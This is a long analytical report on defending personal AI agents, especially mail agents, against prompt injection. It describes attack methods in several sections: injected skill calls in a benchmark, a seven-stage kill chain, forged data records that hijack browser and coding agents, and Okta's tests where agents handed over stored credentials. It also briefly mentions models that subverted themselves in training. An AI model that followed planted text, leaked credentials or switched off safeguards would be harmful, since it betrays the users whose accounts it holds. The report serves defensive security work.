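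OWASP's older list covers applications built on language models in general. A new edition came out in early August 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year in a row. SC Media reports that disclosure of sensitive information is second and excessive agency third. According to the security company Invicti (2026), the prompt injection entry now also covers attacks that cross from one medium to another (such as instructions in an image), attacks that persist in memory, and the damage an agent can do after a successful injection.

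The new edition also uses incident data for the first time. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) counts 7,714 incidents, all from public vulnerability databases. Relatively few of them involved prompt injection, but the practitioners' vote still largely determined the ranking. OWASP discusses the disagreement between the vote and the incident data, but neither settles it, because the vote measures what experts worry about and public databases miss attacks that nobody noticed or recorded.

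Perhaps the most important change is that, according to Citadelo, OWASP now says plainly that developers can't prevent prompt injection and should design systems on the assumption that it will succeed. This brings OWASP's catalogue close to the reasoning behind the Rule of Two.

Two other frameworks fill gaps that a top-ten list leaves. MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base run by the American non-profit MITRE, records case studies and the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Its shared names and identifiers help security teams compare incidents. MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the surrounding ecosystem of agents. Analysts look for threats within and between the layers, which partly addresses Chu's complaint about location. Both frameworks are mainly useful to organisations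 with security staff.

### Testing a personal agent from end to end

Researchers who measure attacks must state their assumptions, because a test needs a precise definition of success. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for OpenClaw in *From Assistant to Double Agent*, using a benchmark called the Personalized Agent Security Bench (PASB).

The attacker in PASB knows the agent's public interface and the documented descriptions of its tools, but not the model's internals, its hidden instructions or the user's secrets. He can write to the agent directly, plant text in outside content, and control a service that returns data to the agent. He can also watch the agent's responses and tool calls and adjust his next attempt. He is in some respects a stronger attacker than the stranger in the dinner example, who can't talk to the agent directly and sees only what it sends him.

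An attack succeeds under PASB's formal definition if at least one of three things happens:

- A protected secret appears in the agent's responses, its tool calls or their results.
- The agent makes a tool call that the scenario forbids.
- Harm occurs after the attacker has stopped supplying input.

The attack success rate is the average over all attack tasks. The condition on secrets is rather broad, because a secret counts as leaked even if no outsider could read it.

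PASB excludes direct compromise of the computer, changes to OpenClaw's code, and data theft that bypasses the agent and its tools. These limits make sense for a study of how the agent behaves, but they also exclude the exposed control panels that Brian Krebs reported on, which remain the clearest case involving real OpenClaw users.

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues used 131 risky skills from OpenClaw's public registry, including skills for sending email, moving money, exporting contacts and resetting passwords. The agent began with an unrelated request, and the result of its first tool call contained an injected instruction to use one of these skills. The attack counted as successful if the agent then called that skill. The most effective attack combined several kinds of wording. With no added defence, it succeeded in 66.8% of trials on Llama-3.1-70B, 61.9% on GPT-4o-mini and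 52.7% on Qwen2.5-7B. Surrounding the prompt with protective text cut these rates to between 17% and 22%.

PASB also tested whether an attacker could change entries in the agent's long-term memory, and checked the files afterwards. The attacks succeeded in 60% to 72% of trials without a defence and in 17% to 20% with the best defence. But the attacker gave instructions to the agent directly, which a stranger sending email can't do. The test also didn't measure how the changed entries affected what the agent did later. Chu found no benchmark that evaluates attacks across sessions. PASB's definition of success includes lasting harm, but its published results only partly fill that gap.

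The percentages are out of date because all three models were small or old by 2026 standards, and newer models resist standard injected instructions far better. The paper also reports averages over N trials without stating N. However, OpenClaw can still run on models like the three tested, and the scenarios remain useful for testing newer ones.

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues describe how an attack can develop over time in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026). A "kill chain" is a sequence of stages, each of which gives the defender a chance to stop the attack. Theirs has seven:

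1. Initial access: hostile text reaches the model.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model past its safety training.
3. Reconnaissance: the model finds out what data and tools it can reach.
4. Persistence: the attack survives in memory or in stored documents.
5. Command and control: the agent fetches new orders from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other people, accounts or devices.
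7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets what he came for, such as data or money.

The dinner message needs only initial access, a brief search for the code, and the final theft. It doesn't have to overcome safety training in the usual sense, because mail agents ordinarily forward emails. The kill chain is more useful for understanding what a patient attacker might do next. He could leave a note in the agent's memory, have the agent check a web page for new instructions, and send similar messages to the user's friends from her address. A supplier that fails to stop the injection could still block those steps, but a quick theft leaves few stages at which to intervene.

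### False data in place of instructions

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes agent data injection, which makes the model mistake an attacker's text for trusted information, such as the name of an email's sender. The agent then carries out the user's request based on false facts, whereas in the attacks discussed so far, the attacker gives the agent an order.

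When an agent fetches email, the mail tool returns each message as a record with labelled fields, separated by punctuation such as quotation marks and braces. The mail service fills in the sender's address, so the agent can normally rely on it. The sender writes the subject and body, so these are untrusted. If an attacker includes text in the body that is laid out like another record, the model may read one email as two, the second with a sender address the attacker chose.

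In the dinner example, the stranger's email could contain what looks like another message from the friend, saying that he has a new email address, offering to pick the user up on Saturday, and asking where she lives. Because the user asked the agent to answer her friend, it sends her home address to the stranger, who also learns that she will be out that evening. The stranger doesn't tell the agent to ignore the user or do anything secret.

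Choi and colleagues express the difference formally. In simplified notation, I stands for the instructions, T for the trusted data, U for the untrusted data and A for the attacker's text. In both kinds of attack, A arrives inside U. The sign ≈ means that the model gives nearly the same output.

- Instruction injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)
- Agent data injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

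Forged records can succeed against a language model even when their punctuation is inexact, whereas an SQL injection has to match the database's syntax exactly. On GPT-5.2, forged records succeeded about 42% of the time with quotation marks that the software had marked as plain text, 43% with curly quotation marks, and 39% with dollar signs in place of quotation marks.

The threat model assumes that the agent, its tools and the mail service all work honestly, and that the attacker can only write content for the agent to fetch. The attacker must also know how the agent formats its data, which he can often learn by reading open-source code or running the product on his own machine. The assumption of an honest agent is normal in this field but may need checking. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison notes an OpenAI report that some models in training had subverted themselves, with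 no text planted by an outsider, through the summaries they wrote when their context filled up.

The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. On a shopping site, the researchers posted a product review containing a fake "Read More" button that carried the internal number of the real "Buy Now" button. When a user asked for a summary of the reviews, the agent tried to open more of them and bought the product instead. Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation, but didn't say which button it was about to click. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the attack because it gave buttons random identifiers that an attacker couldn't predict.

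Similar forgeries made the programming agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI run an attacker's command as if a project's maintainer had recommended it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

The researchers measured how often models make this mistake using 157 test cases built from material such as calendar entries, emails, shared files and web pages. They asked six models simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment, and counted an attack as successful if the model returned the attacker's data. Success rates ranged from 31.3% to 43.3% on records in JSON, a common data format, and from 33.3% to 100% on web pages.

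A further test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's work with email, banking, travel, chat and cloud storage. It had 96 user tasks and 935 instruction attacks, to which the researchers added 108 data injection attacks. When the agent ran on GPT-5.2 without any added defence, the instruction attacks succeeded only 0.2% of the time, and the data injection attacks succeeded far more often.

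| Added defence | What it does | Success rate of data injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for injected instructions in incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Checks whether actions match the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before reading untrusted content | 40.7% |
| Randomised field names | Adds unpredictable characters to the labels | 28.7% |
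| CaMeL, no policy | Uses a separate model to process untrusted data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Applies rules to each tool call | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

Prompt Guard flagged about a third of the instruction attacks but none of the 108 data injections, because it detects the wording of injected instructions and the forged records contained none. AlignmentCheck flagged 14 of the data injections, only one of them for the right reason. It checks whether an agent has stopped doing what the user asked, and these agents were still doing it. Random field names failed as a defense mostly when the agent processed a whole list. For example, an agent adding up a bank history still counted a fake transaction.

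Strict CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. CaMeL's normal version would probably have done better without a bug that dropped the labels from some untrusted data.

These results deserve some caution because the agent test used a single model from December 2025, and researchers who knew the data format wrote the attacks. The 0.2% for instruction attacks was measured on a known set of examples, and an attacker who adapts the wording to the defence might do much better. Still, the defence prevented almost all of one kind of attack and almost none of another, which is evidence that the two need separate tests.

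Data injection doesn't fit the usual definition of indirect prompt injection, which refers to instructions planted by a third party. Choi and colleagues widen the term to include any planted data that makes the agent act against the user's intentions. In OWASP's catalogue, goal hijack fits only loosely because the agent's goal never changes, and context poisoning is probably a closer match. Meta's Rule of Two already covers data injection because it applies to untrustworthy inputs, whether or not they contain instructions. But a designer who relies on trusted senders must have ordinary software check the sender before the model sees the message, because a sender's name in the model's context may be forged.

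A wider definition of the attack is hard to limit. A stranger can also lie in an email, and a person might believe the lie too. Data injection differs from an ordinary lie because the agent processes one message from a stranger as two, one of them from the user's friend, while the user's mail program would show a single message from the stranger. Defining the attack by its result, as any outside content that leads to an action the user didn't intend, would cover both forged records and ordinary lies. It would also make developers responsible for every false statement in an inbox. They can reasonably promise to keep the sender's name attached to the right text, but not that the sender is telling the truth.

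## What do government guidance and formal security standards ask for?

Government guidance on AI agents gives much the same advice as Meta's Rule of Two and OWASP's newer lists. It tells organisations to limit what an agent can access, have a person approve risky actions, and expect some attacks to succeed. Almost all of it is voluntary, and it is written for companies and public bodies rather than for people who connect an agent to their own email. None of the documents discussed here appears to set a maximum attack success rate for agents.

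### The Five Eyes guidance

Six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, jointly wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). One of the six, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026), announced it on 1 May. The guidance is for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and has no legal force.

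Its main advice is that organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A private mailbox is sensitive by any reasonable definition, so a consumer who followed this advice literally wouldn't connect hers. That would stop the dinner message, but she would also lose most of the benefit of a personal agent.

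The advice is also hard to apply task by task. A task that looks low-risk, such as answering a friend's email about Saturday, can be dangerous because the agent needs access to a mailbox that also holds password reset codes.

The agencies sort the risks into five categories. The dinner message arguably involves all of them.

| Category | What it covers | In the dinner example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job requires, or someone misuses its identity | The token lets the agent read all her mail and write to anyone |
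| Design and configuration | The set-up is weak, for example because software checks permissions only once, at the start | She approved the mail connection once, and nothing asks whether this search suits this task |
| Behaviour | The agent acts in harmful ways, by itself or because someone manipulates it | The model follows the planted passage |
| Structural | Problems spread between connected agents, tools and data sources | The search tool passes the stranger's text to the model |
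| Accountability | Nobody can easily trace why the agent acted or who is responsible | The log shows a normal message sent from her account |

The guidance introduces prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models, rather than giving it a category of its own. Its example is phishing emails that cause a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. It also names web search as a source of indirect injection, because search results enter the model's context. Under behaviour risks, it warns that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider, with legitimate access to the organisation's data.

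The guidance's strongest language is about testing. The agencies say that many ways of evaluating agents are sensitive to small changes in wording, vary by scenario, and only partly reflect real use. In their view, these gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". The guidance does not contain the phrase "most persistent and difficult-to-fix", which some secondary accounts say it uses to describe the problem of prompt injection.

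The guidance then lists dozens of recommended practices. For incoming text, these include a clear hierarchy of instructions, filters for prompt injection, and analysis of the text's meaning. According to the guidance, such input controls can partially mitigate many common risks. That seems about right, since the stranger's passage reads like a routine instruction and a filter might well let it through.

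The advice on permissions would help more, but its examples come from the workplace. One is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and another is an email assistant with write access to any inbox. Both agents can reach other people's data. The agent in the dinner example reads only its owner's mail, so it would follow this advice and still leak the code. For a consumer, the excess access is within her own account, where one token covers both her social messages and the messages that can give access to her other accounts.

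The agencies also recommend separating agents by function, with roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator" and strict controls on what one passes to the other. In the dinner example, one agent could read the mail and pass on only the friend's address and the proposed day. A second agent, which never sees the stranger's text, would write the reply. This works only if the first agent is limited to passing on such specific details, because a free-text summary may include the planted instruction.

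The guidance also recommends human approval for some actions, and says that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which ones. It suggests requiring approval where a mistake would do serious harm, such as before deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. An email to an address the user has never written to could reasonably count as sending data out. She would then see the stranger's address before the agent sent the code, though she might not read it carefully.

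Other practices would do little in the dinner example. The agencies want agents to present fresh cryptographic proof of identity before each privileged call, but the agent in that example is genuine and would pass the check.

The guidance divides the security work among developers, vendors and operators. A consumer who runs an agent is in effect its operator, and operators are supposed to monitor the agent's internal processes, audit changes in its privileges and commission penetration tests. No private user will do that, so the supplier would have to do it for them or build the agent to need less monitoring.

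The agencies conclude that, until security practices and standards mature, organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment of risk over efficiency. Reversibility helps when an agent deletes a calendar entry, but not when a stranger has already read a password reset code, so protection against theft depends mainly on containment.

### The NCSC's argument about prevention

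The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) co-wrote the Five Eyes guidance. Five months earlier, it had published a post by David C comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. The post has less formal standing than the joint guidance, but David C explains more clearly why filters are not enough, arguing that models have no separate channels for instructions and data.

David C accepts that techniques such as marking text as data can make an attack harder. He is most wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also warns readers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

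He says there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection properly, which is a weaker claim than saying that nobody can. His argument would not apply to a new kind of model that kept instructions apart from data, but a designer who has to ship a product on today's models can't count on one.

David C concludes that if outside text can influence a model that calls tools, the designer should assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to those tools. For a mail agent, that means assuming a stranger can search the user's inbox and send messages from her account, which the agent's maker obviously wouldn't allow.

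He then recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A model that reads email from unknown outsiders should therefore have no access to privileged tools, and ordinary software outside the model should enforce the limit.

This rule would work against the dinner message. As soon as the search returned the stranger's email, the agent could no longer look for the reset code or send anything in the user's name. But the friend is an outsider too, so the rule, applied strictly, would also stop the agent from checking the user's calendar for Saturday and accepting the invitation.

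A supplier could relax this restriction by giving known contacts a few extra privileges, such as getting a reply in their own thread. Software would then have to verify the sender and fetch only the friend's messages. If the agent searched for every email that mentions Saturday, the friend's and the stranger's emails would enter the same context, and the agent would have to drop to the stranger's privileges.

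David C fears a wave of breaches like those caused by SQL injection if developers now build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites, and it took a decade of break-ins and leaks before better defaults made them rare. The comparison may be too hopeful. Better defaults worked against SQL injection because programmers had a real fix to adopt, whereas defaults for agents would have to limit what the agent can do, which would make it less useful every day.

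### NIST's unfinished work on agents

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidelines that many organisations follow voluntarily. Its centre CAISSI, called CAISI until autumn 2026, does most of its work on agents. So far the centre has mainly gathered evidence and announced plans.

NIST asked for advice on how to secure AI agents and measure their security in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, published on 8 January 2026. The risks it describes include attacks through hostile data (such as indirect prompt injection), models with deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that cause harm by pursuing the wrong objective.

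The request covers agents whose actions make lasting changes outside the agent. It generally excludes chatbots and retrieval systems that don't act autonomously. This limit sensibly keeps the subject manageable, but it leaves a gap for attacks like EchoLeak, which stole data through an assistant that only had to find documents and show an answer. A consumer's mail assistant may work the same way.

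NIST also asked how suppliers document secure use for an agent's users, and how agents should deal with people who aren't using them directly. The friend and the stranger are both in the second group. Neither question was among the nine that NIST told respondents to answer first if they had limited time. Those nine did include how to assess the security of a particular agent and how to undo its unwanted actions.

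*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats are holding back adoption. They also agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help people share information and promote standards. The agreement is informative, but NIST had particularly invited developers, deployers and security researchers to respond. Consumers were free to comment but had little reason to know about the request.

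In February, NIST launched a programme to bring this work together. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the programme should help people adopt agents with confidence and help agents act securely for their users. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research, including on agent identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its planned guidelines as voluntary.

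NIST says it develops security evaluations under that programme partly to inform "consumer comparison". If it published comparable results for the main personal agents, buyers could choose a safer one, and suppliers would have a reason to compete on security. NIST has already tested how easily attackers can hijack agents, but the initiative's page gives no date for a consumer comparison or details of what it would contain.

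NIST's most concrete project for agents is a set of "overlays" for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls such as least privilege and limits on the flow of information. An overlay selects and adapts controls from the catalogue for a particular use. NIST published a concept paper on overlays for AI in August 2025, and THE Journal's *Proposed NIST Cybersecurity Guidelines Aim to Safeguard AI Systems* (2025) reported that the agency planned a public draft of the first one in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September 2026.

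As of its 20 October 2026 update, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), still listed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as "proposed use cases". The only overlay text available was an annotated outline from January, which covers predictive AI. The update mainly changed the project's name, after an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

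So NIST has no control overlay that a supplier could apply to the dinner example today. A finished overlay might help even if it is written for employers. ExecutiveGov describes the kind of agent NIST has in mind as an enterprise copilot that does small jobs such as creating calendar entries. A personal agent does many of the same jobs. But Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic announced personal agents while the overlay for agents was still an idea, and those products already have default settings.

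### Why an injected action is not a "control incident"

In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published finished guidance. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The three agencies say the practices may also apply to those who deploy such agents.

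The document covers what it calls control incidents, in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the rules or safeguards its operator has set to limit its task or keep it under human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any hostile source directed it. According to a footnote, actions resulting from an adversary's prompt injection therefore count as instructed, so the agencies don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

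By this definition, the dinner message does not cause a control incident, because the agent did what the stranger told it to, even though this went against its owner's wishes.

The footnote gives no reason for the exclusion, but the agencies' comparison with older terms suggests one. They explain that a cybersecurity incident targets a system or information, whereas a control incident originates from an AI system. Willison's example of models that subverted themselves during training, with no text from an outsider, is much closer to what the agencies have in mind. In that case, an organisation has to find out what is wrong with its own agent. After an injection, it also has to find out who attacked and how the text got in.

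Injection can still count as a cybersecurity incident under the agencies' guidance. They repeat NIST's existing definition, which includes anything that endangers the confidentiality of information without lawful authority. The stranger has no lawful authority to read the reset code, so the theft fits that definition. The two categories can also overlap, since an agent that acts without instructions may break into someone else's system.

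An injection also doesn't excuse everything the agent does afterwards. Suppose the agent sent the stranger the code and then, without being told to, switched off a safeguard so that it could keep working. Switching off the safeguard might well count as uninstructed.

Forged data is harder to classify. In the shopping test by Choi and colleagues, a fake "Read More" button led the agent to buy a product, although the attacker never told it to buy anything. Whether a hostile source "directed" the purchase depends on how broadly one reads the word. The definition's purpose suggests that it did, because the attacker arranged the outcome, but an operator could argue either way.

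The exclusion will probably affect incident counts most. A company that reported only its control incidents could truthfully publish a low number while strangers regularly took over its customers' agents, so readers would also need the number of security incidents. The company would also have to keep the text that its agents read, because without it the company can't tell whether an agent was hijacked or went wrong without outside interference. The practices do include collecting and retaining evidence.

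Several of the technical measures would help against injection, whatever the incident is called. They include limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, building a way to stop it quickly, and restricting its network connections to a strict list of permitted destinations. Such a list wouldn't stop the dinner message by itself, because the agent's mail service would have to be on it and the stolen code leaves as an ordinary email.

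### Do formal standards require an injection test?

A company can claim to conform to a formal standard, and sometimes an independent auditor checks the claim. Standards can therefore be more useful to consumers than advice, provided the audit covers the right thing.

David C aligned his recommendations with a technical specification from ETSI, a European standards organisation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners link to the later version, the European standard EN 304 223. The standard sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, and it developed from a British government code of practice. Its 13 principles range from design to the disposal of data and models, and it lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software.

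EN 304 223 requires developers to test a system's security before release. It also says a system should have only the permissions its functions need, and that someone should assess the risk of granting them. A supplier could decide that a mail agent needs to read and send mail, record the risk of injection, test the product and release it. It could then plausibly claim to conform, even though the stranger's message in the dinner example still worked.

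ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard from the international bodies ISO and IEC, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which it manages its use of AI. Auditors can certify an organisation against the standard. A certificate is evidence that the organisation has a process for dealing with risks, and a good process may well lead to better agents, but it doesn't show that anyone has tried to hijack a particular agent.

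ISO/IEC 27090, which was still a draft in 2025, directly addresses security threats to AI systems. It is guidance, so it can help developers choose tests and protections, but it contains no requirements for an auditor to certify against.

AIUC-1, a private certification scheme for AI agents, comes closest to requiring a prompt injection test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched it in 2025 and links it to insurance. The scheme is mainly for companies that sell agents to businesses. It combines an audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its agent, including attempted prompt injections, and companies are expected to repeat the tests every quarter.

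| Standard or scheme | What it examines | Injection test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security practices over the system's life | Security testing before release, with no set injection test | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | None prescribed | None |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Threats to AI systems, as guidance | None required | None |
| AIUC-1 | The agent and the company's controls | Yes, repeated quarterly | No general maximum attack success rate apparent |

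Repeated testing is an advantage of AIUC-1. Suppliers often change models and add features, and the ReLeak attacks on Copilot used features that gave data new ways to leak. A certificate based on a single test could be out of date within weeks. A private owner can also revise a scheme faster than an international committee can. But AIUC-1's owner has a commercial interest in companies buying certificates, and customers can learn little from a certificate without seeing what the testers tried and how often it worked.

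A pass mark would at least let buyers compare products and stop suppliers from describing any test at all as proof of security. But a low attack success rate can mislead. If each malicious email has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 emails works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that resists one message will probably resist a copy of it. However, an attacker who learns from each failure may have a better than 63% chance.

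A pass mark would also need a fixed set of attacks, which suppliers could train their models to resist. The Five Eyes agencies' doubts about current evaluations apply here too. If small changes in wording change the result, a score of 0.5% on one set of messages does little to predict the score on another.

A standard could avoid part of this problem by testing what happens after an attack succeeds. Testers would assume that the model has been fooled, plant a reset code in a mailbox, and check whether the software around the model lets the code reach an outside address. The result would depend less on the wording of the attack. Such a test would fit OWASP's and David C's advice to design systems on the assumption that an injection will succeed, but, a little surprisingly, none of these standards makes it a basic requirement.

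### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority took a broader approach in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, released in January 2026. Like most of the guidance above, it is voluntary and addresses organisations that deploy agents. It recommends that they assess and limit risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout an agent's life, and enable users to take responsibility for their part.

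Singapore's framework largely agrees with the Five Eyes guidance. Both recommend narrow access, testing, monitoring, gradual introduction and human approval at important points. But Singapore's framework aims to help organisations use agents well, while the Five Eyes agencies tell them to keep agents away from sensitive work for now. Singapore's approach is easier to follow for a personal mail agent, because it allows sensitive access if the organisation limits what the agent can do with it. However, it also depends more on how well the supplier judges those limits.

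The framework also has more guidance on the person using the agent. It says organisations should tell users what an agent can do and what data it can access, and train them where necessary. In the dinner example, this might lead the user to switch off automatic sending or keep reset codes in a separate mailbox. It wouldn't help her spot the attack as it happened, because the planted passage is in an email that the agent reads but she may never open.

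## Do identity and authorisation standards stop misuse of valid credentials?

They mostly don't. A mail service uses identity standards to check which software is calling it, and authorisation standards to check what the account's owner has allowed that software to do. An agent that follows a stranger's instructions passes both checks, because it is still the right agent and has the owner's permission. The standards do protect people against stolen tokens and shared passwords. A few newer standards could also limit what a hijacked agent can do, but only if mail services and shops adopt them and somebody writes narrow enough permissions.

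### How a user lends an agent her mailbox

Most agents connect to a mail account through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give software limited access to an account without handing over her password. It works roughly like this:

1. The user presses "connect mail" in the agent's app. The app sends her browser to the mail service, along with the agent's registered identifier and a list of the scopes it wants.
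2. The mail service signs her in on its own page, so the agent's supplier never receives her password.
3. The service shows a consent screen listing the scopes, such as reading and sending mail, and she agrees.
4. The service sends her browser back to the app with a one-time code. The supplier's server exchanges the code for an access token and usually a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens later.
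5. Whenever the agent searches or sends mail, the software attaches the access token to the request. The mail service checks that the token is genuine and current and that its scope covers the request.
6. The access token expires, often after about an hour, and the supplier uses the refresh token to get another. The user notices nothing.
7. If she changes her mind, she can revoke the agent's access in her mail account's settings. The refresh token then stops working, though on some services the last access token remains valid until it expires.

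The user makes only one decision, at step 3, and it is about categories of action. Gmail, for example, has separate scopes for reading and sending, but the read-only scope covers the whole mailbox. A narrower scope gives software only the headers of each message, such as the sender and subject. An agent limited to headers couldn't read the stranger's planted passage or, unless the shop puts it in the subject line, the reset code, but it also couldn't read the friend's message about Saturday.

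A permission can also become riskier after the user has granted it, because an agent's capabilities can change while its authorisation stays the same. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group that works on digital identity, calls this "identity drift", according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Suppose a user connected her mail to an assistant that only summarised it, and the supplier later added web browsing. Her consent to reading mail still applies, but the agent can now send what it reads to an outside server.

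### Why passwords and signed-in browsers are worse

Many people give the agent their password instead of using OAuth. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, calls this a common pattern with both personal and workplace accounts.

A password has no scope, so an agent with the user's mail password can do anything she can, possibly including changing the password. To revoke the agent's access, she has to choose a new password and sign in again on her own devices. The mail service can't distinguish the agent's actions from hers, so its records will show her as the author of whatever the agent sends. If she has used the same password elsewhere, a leak also exposes those accounts.

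A signed-in browser is a little better, because the agent can work without knowing the password and many sites ask for it again before changing security settings. But the agent can still do nearly everything the user can on those sites. NIST raises a similar objection to agents that run under the user's account on her computer, as OpenClaw often does. Such an agent can impersonate her and has far more access than most jobs require. NIST suggests running it in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can access.

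The security company Okta spent several months trying to trick agents built on OpenClaw into giving up their credentials. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes one test in which the researchers used no trick. They asked an agent to fill in a form for an invented business, and it entered all its stored credentials, including passwords and API keys, into a visible field. In another test, they simulated a takeover of the Telegram account that controlled an agent. The agent refused to type out a token but then posted a screenshot that showed it.

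Okta, which sells identity software, gives examples without success rates. Its article shows that an agent may give away a password it can access, but not how often this happens. With OAuth, the supplier's server can hold the token and attach it to requests, so that the model never sees it. But OAuth doesn't guarantee this arrangement. In Okta's tests, one agent handed over an OAuth refresh token and only afterwards warned that somebody should revoke it.

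### What the mail service sees

In the dinner example, the user has done everything properly. She connected her mail through OAuth, and the supplier keeps the token on its own server, where the model can't read it. The mail service receives four requests within a few seconds.

| Request | Scope it needs | Is the token valid? | Did the user want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for recent mail about Saturday | Read mail | Yes | Yes |
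| Search for the latest reset code | Read mail | Yes | No |
| Send a message to the stranger | Send mail | Yes | No |
| Send a message to the friend | Send mail | Yes | Yes |

The service can check everything in the third column but nothing in the fourth. It receives neither the user's instruction to her agent nor any indication that the model has just read a passage from a stranger. It could treat a first message to a new address as suspicious, as banks do with unusual payments, but people often write to new addresses.

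Giving the agent its own identity helps mainly after the theft. An opinion article, FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, points out that when an agent uses a person's credentials, a log can show which account acted but not whether the person or the agent was responsible. With a separate identity, the user could at least prove that her agent sent the code, but the agent would still appear in the log as acting on her behalf. Finding out that a stranger was behind it would require a record of what the agent had read.

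Companies that sell identity software sometimes promise more. Auth0, which belongs to Okta and sells an identity layer for agents, presents such a layer in *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) as the best way to stop goal hijacking and tool misuse. It describes the layer as a cryptographic boundary that holds even when an attacker has manipulated the agent's goals. The boundary is real, but the stranger in the dinner example never has to cross it, because the agent is already allowed to search and send. Auth0's description of identity as a way to limit the damage is more convincing. The company also admits that an identity provider can't stop some attacks at the source, such as one through a faulty software library, but it doesn't include goal hijacking among them.

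### Shorter, bound and more detailed tokens

Three improvements to OAuth come up repeatedly in discussions of agents: tokens that expire quickly, tokens that only their rightful holder can use, and permissions that describe a particular action.

Auth0 gives the example of a short-lived token that is valid for 15 minutes and can query only the dataset a job needs. If it leaks, a thief has little time to use it and can reach little data. But the 15-minute limit doesn't stop the dinner message, which takes effect in seconds, while the agent is doing a task the user requested.

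Expiry would help more if the agent had no token between tasks. The stranger could then succeed only when the user had asked for something involving her mail, not during an automatic check of the inbox at night. But an agent that checks accounts unprompted, like Claude Duet, must be able to get new tokens by itself. For such products, a short token lifetime mostly protects against thieves who copy a token.

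**Sender-bound tokens.** An ordinary access token is a bearer token, so anybody who holds it can use it. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension published in 2023, ties the token to a cryptographic key held by the software that requested it. When an agent connects to a mail service, for example, its software creates a private key and a matching public key, and the service's authorisation server ties the token to the public key. With each request, the software sends a short statement of the request's type, destination address and time, signed with the private key. The mail service refuses the request if the signature doesn't match the public key tied to the token.

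NIST expects DPoP to reduce many kinds of token theft. DPoP would probably have helped some owners of the exposed OpenClaw control panels, whose leaked files contained tokens that anyone could use. It would not have helped if the private key was stored in the same plaintext file as the tokens, because the key would have leaked too.

In the dinner example, nobody steals a token. The agent's own software makes the request to send the code and signs it with the right key, as it would any other request. DPoP therefore correctly shows the mail service that the request comes from the user's agent.

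**Detailed authorisation requests.** Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), also from 2023, is the only one of the three that could stop the dinner message. Instead of asking for a broad scope such as "send mail", software sends the authorisation server a structured description of what it wants to do. For a payment, this might be the amount, the currency and the recipient. For the dinner invitation, it might look like this:

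- Action: read messages from the friend's address.
- Action: send one reply in the friend's thread.
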